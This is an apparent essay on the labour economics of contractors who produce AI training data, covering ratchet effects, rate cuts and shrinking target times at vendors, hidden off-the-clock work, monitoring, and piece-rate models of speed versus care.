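People held back when the cut depended on their own output. Someone of average ability could earn about $14.70 over the two periods by stopping at 29 letters, compared with $11.40 by working as fast as possible. When the cut depended on the output of seven people who couldn't talk to each other, restriction almost disappeared, as one would expect from the arithmetic of the 5,000 workers. It returned after three minutes of conversation, even though nobody could see what the others were producing or punish anyone for breaking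 an agreement. The evidence for the effect of conversation is weaker in a comparison of session averages, since there were only seven sessions in each condition, but the clustering of output at 28 and 29 letters is hard to explain any other way.

Holding back also lowered later output. In the second period, the fixed-rate workers improved to about 44.6 letters, while those in the individual condition managed 39.8. Some workers in the individual condition were by then on 10 cents, so Cardella and Depew tested another 51 people who all went from 20 cents to 10 regardless of output. They averaged 43.6, so the lower rate explains little of the gap. The experimenters attributed most of it to lost practice, but the design can't rule out that people who had settled into a slow pace also kept to it out of habit.

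Cardella and Depew advise firms to judge workers' productivity as a group where they can, especially if the workers are remote and rarely talk. Data vendors are well placed to do this. But the experiment made the ratchet unusually easy to see, because participants knew the threshold, the size of the cut and that it was certain to come. The task was also almost impossible to do badly. Taking longer over a letter didn't change the result, but someone who takes longer over a preference label may be reading the answers properly.

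In a field experiment that Cardella and Depew review, Bellemare and Shearer worked with a tree-planting firm. The firm started planters on a trial piece rate and told them it would raise the rate if their output after a few days was lower than output on similar ground with a fixed rate. Planters produced 20% to 40% less than when the firm committed to a rate. The drop was smaller when they had less time left to benefit from a higher rate, which fits the point about projects that may not last.

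### Whether competition helps

A worker who can leave has some protection from a rate cut. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) had participants play firms and workers. Many high-ability workers hid their ability when they were tied to one firm. This behaviour nearly disappeared when there was competition in the labour market, whether conditions favoured the firms or the workers.

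In *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, Carmichael and Macleod (2000) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that in a competitive environment firms inevitably cut piece rates and workers inevitably keep good ideas to themselves. The conclusions probably differ because the workers are hiding different things. Workers who are hiding their own ability can take it to a rival who will pay for it. But if they are hiding a quicker way of doing the job, the firm can teach it to anyone once it has seen it, and a firm that keeps paying the old rate has higher costs than one that doesn't.

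Contractors who make alignment data hide both and have trouble selling either. Their confidentiality agreements let them describe past projects to other vendors only in general terms. Matthew McMullen, a strategy and operations executive with about a decade in the industry, told Dzieza that this silence gives the AI developers their pricing power, because raters who can't prove what they have done can't ask to be paid for it. So the kind of competition that removed the ratchet effect in the laboratory is probably weaker here than the number of vendors suggests.

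### Shorter times and lower rates

When a vendor pays by the hour up to a target time, shortening the target is a rate cut. At $30 an hour, reducing the target from two hours to one lowers the maximum pay for a task from $60 to $30, although the advertised rate hasn't changed.

Dzieza interviewed a retail expert who was trying to stump models with requests for analytics dashboards. Her target time fell from eight hours a task to five and then to three and a half, and she ended up asking chatbots for help. Nearly every Mercor worker he spoke to said that demands grew while time and pay shrank as a project went on. One woman moved to a project almost identical to her first, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to stump the model in the same amount of time.

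The largest documented cut came on 11 November 2025, when Mercor ended a Meta project called Musen, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Musen had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak and paid $21 an hour. Workers had recently heard that the client was happy and that the project would run to the end of the year. Mercor then invited them to a project called Nova at $16 an hour. A contractor who joined Nova said the tasks were the same, and Dzieza's sources agreed. Workers who moved to Nova would have needed 31% more hours to earn the same amount.

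In its email to the workers, Mercor presented the new $16 rate as a trade for steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours on Nova, and said the rate would "offer greater earning stability". A spokesperson called the information about the project inaccurate but wouldn't say which details were wrong, and added that Mercor tells people throughout that the work is temporary. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Brendan Foody, the chief executive, said Musen's job descriptions and onboarding materials also described the work as temporary. Neither of them disputed the two hourly rates. Steadier hours could matter to someone who had spent weeks waiting for tasks, but no published figures show whether Nova provided them.

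Closing one project and opening another is very close to reclassifying a job. Mercor could truthfully say it had never lowered the rate on Musen.

Google's raters have also been given less time per task. In 2023, some of those working on Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, had as little as three minutes to judge an answer, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* summarises. Two years later, Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of the vendor GlobalLogic for The Guardian, in an article that Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One of them had 30 minutes for each task when she joined in early 2024. Six months later she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words each, and she had begun to doubt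 the quality of her work. At GlobalLogic's starting wage of $21 an hour for the more skilled raters, halving the time would cut the labour cost of a task from $10.50 to $5.25.

Another rater, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, started with no time limit. Within days her managers were asking why a task had taken an hour, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". Google said that the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and don't directly affect its models. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

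The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of one person's pay falling, that of a worker at an unnamed annotation company. Her rate went from $40 an hour to $35 and then $25, and the company shortened the time it paid for at the full rate. Once that time ran out, she earned about $14 an hour until the task expired. A supervisor once told her, reluctantly, that her quality was high but that she wasn't supposed to use all the time available. She never found out how the company measured speed or what she should aim for. Unlike the participants in Texas, who could stop at exactly 29, she didn't know of a threshold she could stop at, and working slowly counted against her.

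### Cuts that start with the contract

None of these workers could see the agreement between the vendor and the AI developer, which can force a rate cut no matter how fast they work. In its advice to developers, the vendor micro1 describes a common arrangement in which the developer pays a fixed price per task while the vendor pays its annotators by the hour. The vendor keeps the difference, so it has a strong reason to hurry the annotators.

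According to Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, a guide for developers, setting that fixed price can take weeks or a pilot project, because the vendor has to estimate how long the task takes, how many people will review it and what margin will remain. Mercor adds that the instructions are "all but guaranteed to change within a month", and then someone has to price the work again.

Suppose a vendor quotes $100 a task, expecting two hours of work at $40 an hour. It pays workers $80 and keeps $20 for its other costs and profit. The developer then adds requirements, and the task takes two and a half hours. Labour now costs $100 and the vendor keeps nothing. If the developer won't pay more, the vendor can get its $20 back by lowering the hourly rate to $32, or by continuing to pay for only two hours.

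People across the industry gave Dzieza similar accounts. After the pause that follows each batch, the developer may ask for something slightly different. The new instructions take longer to follow than the vendor estimated, so the vendor cuts pay or tells people to speed up. Workers can therefore get a harder task and a shorter target time together, which makes little sense if the target is supposed to reflect how long the task takes.

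Competition for the next contract has a similar effect. A worker at Digitive, which supplies raters to GlobalLogic, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a meeting with the man in charge of its Google rating projects. He said the company hadn't won the project yet, so the raters would have no job unless they got their times down, which meant they had to work fast before there was any price to protect.

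### Cuts that start with a queue of applicants

A vendor can also lower pay because enough people will accept less. Mercor's $16 rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively hire in those states at that rate but that people already on the project there could continue, and some did. One contractor told Business Insider that the workers had wanted to boycott Nova but couldn't afford to. Vendors pay nothing to keep extra contractors waiting, and Dzieza describes thousands of applicants for new projects.

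GlobalLogic seems to have lowered its costs by changing whom it hired. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, full-time "super raters", the more skilled group, initially earned $28 to $32 an hour, and the company later brought in people through outside contractors at $18 to $22. It paid the later group about a third less for the work, without cutting any individual's rate.

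Most of the surplus workers are generalists. In the months before Nova, Scale AI cut a team of generalist contractors, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed more than 500 data labellers while shifting towards specialists. Foody said in September 2025 that Mercor's average rate was $95 an hour. Experts whom the vendor can't easily replace have some room to refuse a lower rate, but the people on Nova had very little.

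Working slowly protects workers only against a rate cut that their own speed would trigger. If a vendor is losing money because the task has grown, slower work adds to the loss and makes a cut more likely. If hundreds of people are waiting to join, a slow worker is easier to replace.

The Nova cut looks much more like a response to surplus labour or a cheaper contract than like a ratchet, since Mercor lowered the hourly rate for everyone at once and nobody has reported that the Musen workers were unexpectedly fast. The shrinking target times are harder to explain, because a vendor would shorten the target if it noticed people finishing early, but also if it had underbid. Telling these apart would require the completion times from before each change and the price the developer was paying, and vendors publish neither.

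Workers don't have that information either, so they have to act on what they believe. Someone who has watched a target fall from eight hours to three and a half could reasonably conclude that finishing early is a mistake, even if the target fell because the contract was badly priced.

### What it would cost to keep a rate

Gibbons's analysis implies that a vendor can remedy this by promising not to cut the rate, provided workers believe the promise. In the illustration, a vendor that committed to $60 a task would get 32 tasks from each worker every 40 hours, compared with 25 if workers held back by taking 1.6 hours a task. It would pay $60 a task in either case, so it would get 28% more work at no extra cost per task.

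Promising not to cut the rate costs the vendor money once workers speed up. The vendor can then see that the task takes 1.25 hours and that it could probably pay $37.50. Keeping the promise means giving up $22.50 per task, or $225,000 on a batch of 10,000, while a rival that made no such promise can offer the developer a lower price.

Some employers have managed to commit to not cutting piece rates. Carmichael and Macleod point to nineteenth-century English cotton spinning and the Lincoln Electric Company in the United States, and argue that such commitment is possible where competition is limited. *When Piece Rates Work* explains that employers and workers in the Lancashire cotton mills negotiated lists of standard piece rates, which gave workers a share of the gains from better techniques, and that the local community enforced the lists. Firms stopped cutting rates and workers stopped restricting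 output. The lists depended on both sides wanting to keep competition out, and on people living close enough together to know if a mill owner broke the agreement. A vendor that recruits worldwide under confidentiality agreements meets neither condition.

Fixed task prices would also be hard to maintain when the tasks change every month. A vendor would have to reprice after each new set of instructions, and could use each repricing to cut pay. An hourly rate can stay the same when the instructions change. Mercor and micro1 both recommend that developers pay by the hour, with the vendor adding a percentage to the worker's wage. The vendor then earns less if it lowers the wage, but the developer takes on the risk of slow work and loses a predictable price per label. Mercor concedes that people paid by the hour have no incentive to be efficient, and suggests hiring well and following up on obvious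 outliers. It also describes a cap on paid time per task as a possible addition, but warns that a cap discourages people from taking complex tasks.

Mercor says it uses this percentage model. Its workers still report falling rates and shrinking times, so the model evidently doesn't commit the company to avoiding such cuts. The developer can ask for cheaper labour, and a vendor that refuses may lose the whole contract.

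A developer could make the commitment instead, by requiring its vendors to pay a minimum. A rater wrote in Fortune (2024) that Google announced such a rule in 2019, with a floor of $15 an hour, and later withdrew it. Google said it did this to make clear that it was not a joint employer of the vendors' staff, a status that could have made it responsible for their pay and benefits. The rater had started at $14 an hour and was still earning that almost two years later, and other raters had started at $12 and even $10.

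Even if the rate never falls, contractors earn little without enough hours. micro1 says it usually assigns its experts for at least ten hours a week. If a vendor guaranteed 1,000 contractors ten hours a week each at $50 an hour, it would have to pay them $500,000 for each week that work paused while the developer tested the latest batch.

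## Whether remote data workers restrict output

The machinists in Roy's shop worked beside the same men for months, knew roughly what the others turned in, and could make life unpleasant for anyone who exceeded the output ceiling. The company rarely fired them, and they expected the work to last. Contractors who make alignment data from home mostly lack these conditions. Most reporting on them describes people racing each other for tasks and sometimes working longer than they bill, which is the opposite of output restriction.

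### Conditions the factory met

A contractor rarely has the same workmates for long. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a screenwriter describes doing 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months, on one of them under the name ri611. Katya, a pseudonymous worker Dzieza interviewed, had been on her first Mercor project for two days when the company paused it. A few days later, a supervisor announced that it was over. Some vendors offer more stability. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a public set of preference labels, the vendor Translated restricts sign-ups and matches its annotators with jobs, partly to prevent excessive competition for work. Raters employed by vendors can also stay for years.

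Contractors also can't see much of each other's output. On Katya's second project, everyone watched a bar that showed how many tasks were left but not who was taking them. Workers may not need to see each other's output to restrict their own, since the letter-stuffers in Texas held back after a three-minute talk without seeing each other's work. But they were in groups of seven and knew the exact threshold, whereas Mercor's Nova project had more than a thousand people.

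Restricting output also requires someone to punish workers who exceed the limit. Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi (2017), in *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework*, point out that strikers at a factory could block the gate. Online labour markets give workers no comparable way to affect one another's work, so they can't enforce a strike. They can't enforce an informal limit on output for the same reason.

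Job security is weaker still. Workers on Surge AI's platform use the phrase "the dash of death" for logging in to find no tasks on their dashboard and no explanation. One man who lost his work this way wondered whether he had done too much or his quality had slipped, and the support button no longer worked. An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that he earned $20 to $30 for about three days of comparing model answers, but that the company then suspended his account for an unspecified breach and paid him nothing. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but wouldn't answer specific questions. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, reviewed 143 papers on online gig work and report that suspension without notice is a recurring problem.

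Finally, workers have reason to hold back only if they expect the project to continue, and Katya's first one stopped almost at once. New workers may have an extra reason to hurry. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) found that the algorithms that hand out tasks systematically disadvantage people with less experience, so a newcomer who works slowly may take longer to reach the better work.

Employed raters come closest to meeting these conditions. They tend to have longer tenures and known target times, and some have a union. But many raters surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity found their target times too short, which leaves them little spare capacity to hide.

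### What the history of piecework predicted

Alkhatib and colleagues begin with a group of pieceworkers who resemble today's contractors more closely than Roy's machinists do. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer George Airy split the calculations for navigation tables into steps that needed only basic algebra. He posted the work to young men and paid them by the piece. Two of them did each calculation, and another person compared the answers. Airy dismissed them at 23. They had little contact with one another, so they had almost no chance to organise.

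From this and later cases, Alkhatib and colleagues made three predictions about online work. One was that it would stay fairly simple, because piece rates require output that someone can check quickly. They found no compelling historical evidence that online work would become much more complex than factory piecework. By 2026 it had plainly become so. Mercor assembles teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers who role-play a company and write a hundred or more emails, slide decks and forecasts for it. The reasoning about piece rates has held up better than the prediction, since Mercor pays for this work mainly by the hour, and the rubrics that other contractors write are an expensive attempt to make the quality of complex work measurable.

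They also thought companies would train workers in narrow specialities, as wartime factories had done with women new to engineering. Vendors have instead mostly recruited people who already had the expertise and couldn't find better work. Training seems poor, since 87% of AWU-CWA and TechEquity's respondents said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

The third prediction was that scattered workers would share the old grievances but struggle to act on them together until they had somewhere to coordinate. The Nova episode fits the prediction well, because thousands of people saw the same work reappear at lower pay and many took it anyway.

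Alkhatib and colleagues had hoped that more considerate human managers would ease the tension that automated management created. Mercor at first gave its contractors human supervisors, and early recruits told Dzieza they were treated well. Later recruits described inexperienced managers who threatened to remove anyone too slow. Chris, a television producer, said that workers who asked for guidance were sent a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and told to use their judgment.

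### Traces of the old habits

Avoiding badly paid work is the easiest of the factory habits to find online. Workers on Mechanical Turk share tips about high-paying tasks in forums and rate requesters on a site called Turkopticon. When they find a good type of task, they often do many in a row. The men Roy studied had to stay on a badly paid job and work slowly, but a worker on an open marketplace can leave it for someone else.

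Refusing work is riskier on a vendor's project. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed against Mercor in December 2025 say one man accepted a project and then found he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts. They say he risked deactivation if he abandoned it. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), a study of crowd work on harmful content, found that workers wanted a way to skip such tasks without penalty. Some also wanted higher pay for them, but task designers worried that the money would draw workers into material they would otherwise avoid.

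Saving up easy work is harder for remote data workers than it was in a factory. The bank wiring men could hold back finished units for a slow day, but an Outlier task expires on a timer. On a project like Katya's, a task left for tomorrow would go to another worker within minutes. Dzieza's article contains no example of anyone hoarding tasks.

Capped hourly pay gives workers a clear motive to fill the whole allotted time. The annotator in The Spinoff whose supervisor asked her not to do so may have been stretching the work, or she may simply have been careful. (Reporting hours that one hasn't worked is a separate matter, and a dishonest one.)

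Researchers who buy annotation seem to expect slower work under hourly pay. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed outside annotators paid per conversation and in-house annotators paid hourly, and noted that the hourly wage "discourages quantity". This was a caveat about possible bias, and the in-house group also did most of the reviewing, so the study didn't measure whether anyone restricted their output.

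*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of how well AI agents do office work, has a safeguard against annotators working slowly. To measure how long each task takes a person, it assigned the task to two annotators at random and timed both, including any revisions after a failed quality check. It then scored the annotators partly on their speed relative to each other, so one who slowed down alone would lose points. Two annotators could avoid this by slowing down equally, but random pairing makes that hard to arrange.

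No one in Dzieza's article warns a colleague to slow down the way Starkey warned Roy. The workers he quotes advise each other on how to stay awake for the next batch. Such warnings may exist on forums, but an anonymous post telling people to work slowly would show only that someone gave that advice.

### Working off the clock

Speed matters on these projects because slow workers may get no tasks. On Katya's second project, managers would announce that tasks would arrive in half an hour. Everyone stopped what they were doing and worked as fast as they could until the tasks ran out, then went back to politely asking supervisors for more hours. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, repeated a colleague's comparison of the workers to fish in a bowl, where only those that reach the top quickly get fed.

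Once Chris had a task, a program called Insightful tracked everything he did on his computer. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive, and if he stopped typing for a few minutes, it prompted him to say whether he had been working. He began switching it off while he read the instructions and when he ran past the target time. A retail expert on another project switched it off to get help from a chatbot. These individual accounts can't show how common the practice is.

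Hidden overtime of this kind makes tasks look quicker than they are. Suppose five people do the same task at $30 an hour with a two-hour target, and each stops the clock at two hours but keeps working until the task is finished:

| Hours actually needed | Hours recorded | Pay | Earnings per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | $45 | $30.00 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | $60 | $30.00 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | $60 | $24.00 |
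| 3.0 | 2.0 | $60 | $20.00 |
| 3.5 | 2.0 | $60 | $17.14 |

The task takes 2.5 hours on average, but the vendor's records show 1.9, so the two-hour target looks generous and nobody appears to have missed it.

If the vendor now lowers the target to the recorded average of 1.9 hours, and everyone who needs longer stops the clock there, the next average is 1.82 hours. A third round gives about 1.76. The target keeps falling towards 1.5 hours, the time of the fastest person, although nobody has become faster. Vendors don't publish how they set their targets, so this rule is only an illustration, but any method that relies on recorded times will have some of the same bias.

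Removing people who overrun adds to the error. If the three slower workers had recorded their time honestly and been removed for it, the remaining two would average 1.75 hours.

By restricting output, Roy's machinists made jobs look slower than they were, which protected the price, whereas Chris made his look quicker, which gave Mercor grounds to shorten the target. He was in effect a rate-buster who earned nothing extra. In a machine shop, the others would have noticed him still at his bench, but on a remote project neither his colleagues nor the vendor can easily see the extra hour.

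This also limits what completion times could show about why targets fall. If the records showed people finishing well under the target time just before it was cut, they might have been working faster or working off the clock.

### Monitoring and hidden rules

A platform can measure every click without sending a man with a stopwatch, as Taylor had to. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, and announced them in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. According to the complaints, up to 19 trackers monitor people working on Outlier and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, adds that the research group DiPLab found the data could be turned into a video replay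 of a whole work session.

Scale rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing by early November, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Mercor faces similar accusations. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, plaintiffs in the United States say Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, but Mercor strongly disputes this.

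Vendors say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to catch people who use AI. The software also makes idling harder to hide than in Roy's shop, where he could sit and talk for half a shift. But an activity log is a poor test of output restriction, because someone stalling over a long answer and someone reading it closely both produce few keystrokes.

Remote data workers usually know much less about how the vendor judges them. Alexandros Minotakis, in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy*, compares this with the game of making out that Burawoy described, in which machinists knew the standard for each job and what they would earn for beating it. Foremen helped them make out, and sometimes went along with output restriction when the men thought a rate was untenable.

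Minotakis's modern examples are delivery riders, who look for the best place to wait near a popular restaurant or try to work out how many offers they can decline before the app sends them worse ones. Riders compete to figure out a system they can't see, and when their pay suddenly changes, they can become more frustrated than players who know the rules. Minotakis concludes that this sort of game produces more fragile consent than Burawoy's did.

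His argument probably applies to data workers too, although he doesn't discuss them. Dzieza found that their success depended on each platform's "mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Workers who don't know the recipe can still compete, and may work harder because they never know when they have done enough. But they can't agree on a safe maximum, like the $1.29 an hour that Roy's machinists settled on, unless they have some idea what speed would lead to a rate cut.

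### Silence, forums and lawsuits

Confidentiality terms make such an agreement harder to reach. Contractors who discover which AI company they are working for are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. On public forums, they worry so much about breaking the rules that they replace project code names with their own, calling a project named Raven "Poe". Advice about how long a Raven task should take is then of little use to workers who don't realize that "Poe" is their project.

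Private channels belong to the vendor, which can close them. When contractors arrived on Nova, they found that all but two Slack channels were gone, including those for help and casual conversation, and that they could no longer message each other directly. Then someone emailed support, and the message somehow went to everyone on the project, more than a thousand people. Contractors used reply-all to share their confusion and anger.

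Others complained on Mercor's official Reddit forum, but company representatives deleted the posts, so workers set up two forums of their own. There they could warn each other about falling pay or impossible targets. The forums are less suited to organising a slowdown because Mercor can read them too.

A union can provide a more lasting group. AWU-CWA and TechEquity call on AI companies and their contractors to let data workers organise and bargain without fear of breaching confidentiality agreements. Organising still carries risks. Outlook Business reported that raters working on Google's AI had lost their jobs after demanding better pay and trying to unionise. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Dzieza that people who sell their expertise as data may need union-like bodies with some collective ownership of it, to stop companies playing them off against each other on price. Alkhatib and colleagues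 suggested the smaller step of letting groups of workers jointly reject a task from a platform. That would give them some of the bargaining power Starkey sought by going slow on the hinge base, without having to spend a shift working slowly.

Lawsuits over employment status could also help, because US labour law protects employees who act together over pay but excludes independent contractors. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports that a lawsuit filed in Texas on 8 May 2026 accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 people. A month later, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). If the judge agrees, contractors will probably have to pursue their claims individually and in private.

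Government enforcement has been uncertain. Gazetteer SF reported that the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale AI on 9 May 2025, the same day that a former worker, Chloe Agape, filed a new wage suit against the company. Scale's California settlement left undecided whether its workers were employees. Even a victory for the workers might have limited effect. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor and several other platforms, told Dzieza that Uber needs drivers who are physically in a city, but a data company can recruit where labor is cheaper.

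If workers won employee status, hidden overtime would become a legal problem for the vendor. US employers generally have to pay employees for work they know about or should know about, including off-the-clock work. The vendor would have a reason to find the hours that Chris was hiding, and would have to account for them when setting target times.

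## How paying for speed affects care

A contractor working to a target time can usually save minutes by reading the model's answers less closely, and nobody can tell from the finished label that she did. Economists call this the multitask problem. Paying people for the part of a job that can be measured leads them to put less effort into the rest.

Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the standard explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output and their workers would respond to incentives. One of their examples was the debate over paying schoolteachers according to test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while critics thought they would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right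 even if the test is perfectly reliable, because paying for scores gives teachers a reason to shift effort away from whatever the test leaves out.

### Quantity, care and the price per label

A simplified version of their model fits a contractor who labels data. She chooses how much to produce, *q*, and how much care to take, *a*. The effort costs her

(*q*² + *a*²) ÷ 2 + *γqa*,

where *γ* (gamma) measures how much harder each kind of effort makes the other. She earns *b* for each unit of quantity and nothing for care. But she likes to do a job properly, and each unit of care is worth *m* to her. She increases both kinds of effort until a little more of either would cost her as much as it brings in, which gives two conditions:

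*b* = *q* + *γa* and *m* = *a* + *γq*.

Solving them together gives

*q* = (*b* − *γm*) ÷ (1 − *γ*²) and *a* = (*m* − *γb*) ÷ (1 − *γ*²).

With *m* at 0.6 and *γ* at 0.5, a higher piece rate has these effects:

| Pay per unit of quantity (*b*) | Quantity (*q*) | Care (*a*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 |

Raising the rate from 0.4 to 1 cuts care by three-quarters. The worker is as conscientious as before, since *m* stays the same, but she now loses more pay by slowing down.

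If the buyer values a unit of quantity and a unit of care at 1 each, the best piece rate for buyer and worker combined is 1 − *γ*, or 0.5. Paying the full value of the quantity, *b* = 1, would be too much, because each extra unit of quantity reduces care by half a unit. The buyer should pay less for quantity if it values care more.

Rearranging the second condition gives *a* = *m* − *γq*. The piece rate does not appear in this equation, so in this model care depends on how fast she works, whatever makes her work that fast. If a vendor paid her by the hour but required an output of 0.93, she would take the same 0.13 units of care as she does at a piece rate of 1. A tight target time can therefore reduce care as much as paying per label does.

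Holmstrom and Milgrom's main case is more extreme. They assumed that a worker can divide a single pool of attention however he likes. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but can't measure his courtesy or attention to detail. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time, the builder puts all his attention into that. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when a job done without care is worthless, the homeowner should pay a fixed price and no bonus. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and divide it as asked.

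### When the trade-off goes away

The two kinds of effort can also reinforce each other. If *γ* were −0.5 in the example, raising the piece rate from 0.4 to 1 would increase care from 1.07 to 1.47. This could happen where studying the instructions properly on the first day makes an annotator faster and more accurate for the rest of the project.

The vendor can also measure quality and pay for it. If it kept the piece rate at 1 but added 0.3 for each unit of care, care would return to 0.53 and quantity would fall only to 0.73. Holmstrom and Milgrom observed that manufacturers who use piece rates often monitor quality closely. Data vendors try to monitor quality with reviewers and gold questions, which are tasks with known answers that vendors mix in without telling workers.

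A piece rate may even improve quality when workers don't know how closely the employer is checking. In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) hired 66 people through a temporary employment agency to prepare fundraising letters over two days. The workers, who didn't know they were in an experiment, had to match each letter to its address label, read it to see which enclosures it needed, and look up the address in a long list. Some earned $9 an hour, and the rest earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents an envelope.

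| | Hourly wage | Piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 35 | 31 |
| Envelopes per hour | 14 | 13 |
| Critical errors per 100 envelopes, such as a letter to the wrong household | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Other packing errors per 100 envelopes | 47 | 35 |
| Errors in the address records per 100 envelopes | 49 | 20 |

The piece-rate workers were about as fast as the others and made fewer errors. The difference was clear for record-keeping errors. It was weaker for critical errors once the economists adjusted for the workers' backgrounds and the day, and for other packing errors it could easily have been chance.

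Al-Ubaydli and colleagues argue that the piece-rate workers took more care because they inferred that an employer who bothers to count each person's envelopes probably checks them too. These workers also earned about $1.60 an hour more, so they might have been careful out of gratitude. The economists ran a laboratory game and a second field experiment to test this, and concluded that uncertainty about the checking explained the care better.

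But the incentive to hurry was weak. One more envelope an hour raised a worker's pay by about 2%, and output didn't rise, so nobody was giving up care for speed. Two days was also too short for the temps to learn what their employer overlooked. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues contrast them with the workers in a 2006 study by Johnson and colleagues. Those workers had been in the job long enough to know how well their employer monitored quality, and the quality of their work fell under piece rates. An annotator in her first week may well assume that someone checks everything, but after several hundred tasks she has a good idea of what reviewers catch.

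### Windshields and shoes

*Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) is the best-known study of a switch to piece rates. Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate during 1994 and 1995. The piece rate was about $20 for each piece of glass, with a guarantee of roughly $11 an hour. Lazear had monthly output records for 3,707 installers, most of whom worked under both systems.

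Output per installer was 36% higher under the piece rate, after adjusting for the month and year. When Lazear compared each installer's output before and after the switch, the gain was 20%, which is the effect of piece rates on effort. The other 16 points came mostly from changes in who worked there, because the switch made the most productive installers less likely to leave and helped Safelite hire others like them. *Performance Pay Productivity*, the published version, puts the overall gain at 44%.

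Even the 20% may not all come from the chance to earn more. At these average rates, an installer had to fit 4.4 pieces of glass in an eight-hour day before the piece rate paid more than the guarantee, and the average under the new system was 3.2. Like Roy's machinists on a bad job, many installers would have earned no more for a little extra effort. Lazear suggests that Safelite may have become less tolerant of people who kept falling back on the guarantee. If so, some of them were probably working faster to keep their jobs.

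A badly fitted windshield usually broke soon afterwards, and Safelite knew who had installed it. That installer had to replace it in his own time and pay for the new glass before he could take another paid job. Under another arrangement, Safelite gave the unpaid repair to a random worker in the same shop, and colleagues put pressure on anyone who caused too many. A data vendor can reject a bad label, but a careless preference label doesn't cause an obvious failure soon afterwards, as a badly fitted windshield usually does.

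Studies in which piece rates left quality unharmed may not hold for firms that monitor quality less closely. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues point out that an economist can detect a fall in quality only if someone has recorded quality, and a firm with good records can use them to penalise bad work. Such studies therefore tend to come from firms that already discouraged workers from sacrificing quality for speed. Johnson and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the work far more thoroughly than a manager normally would.

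The economists Richard Freeman and Morris Kleiner studied a shoe manufacturer that replaced piece rates with time rates, a change that Monthly Labor Review (2005) calls difficult and contentious. Productivity fell, as Lazear's results would predict. But the company spent less on quality assurance and wages, wasted less material and paid less in workers' compensation. It could also more easily change what it made, and these gains together outweighed the lost output.

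The company's productivity figures left out the inspectors because they didn't work on the shop floor. This made piece rates look more efficient than they were. Similarly, if a vendor counts labels per annotator-hour and ignores the reviewers, rushed work can look cheaper than it is.

*Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing* reports a similar pattern at four plants in two companies that replaced piece rates with hourly pay or a share of the plant's gains. Workers did worse on tasks that were easy to observe and better on those that were hard to observe, and profits rose. This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict, although the plants also changed their production methods, so the results can't all be attributed to the new pay. According to NBER's *The Decline of 'Piece Rate' Compensation in Manufacturing*, one of the companies made car parts and the other made shoes.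 The shoe company may be the one Freeman and Kleiner studied, which would make the two findings less independent than they look.

### Typists who chose how to be paid

Herbst (2025) tested hourly pay on work much closer to data labelling in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*. He hired 3,030 people on Prolific, an online marketplace for short tasks, to type out handwritten text for five minutes, a job that companies often commission to train AI. Everyone got $1 for taking part. A control group also earned 3 cents for each correct sentence. The others could choose between that piece rate and a fixed payment, which ranged from 10 cents to $1.75, equivalent to $1.20 to $21 an hour.

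Slow typists have more reason to choose fixed pay, so comparing them directly with piece-rate workers would exaggerate how much fixed pay reduces output. Herbst avoided this by assigning the offers at random and measuring how much average output fell as more people accepted the better offers. Fixed pay reduced output by 6.4%, or by about 4.7% after he adjusted for the workers' employment and demographic backgrounds.

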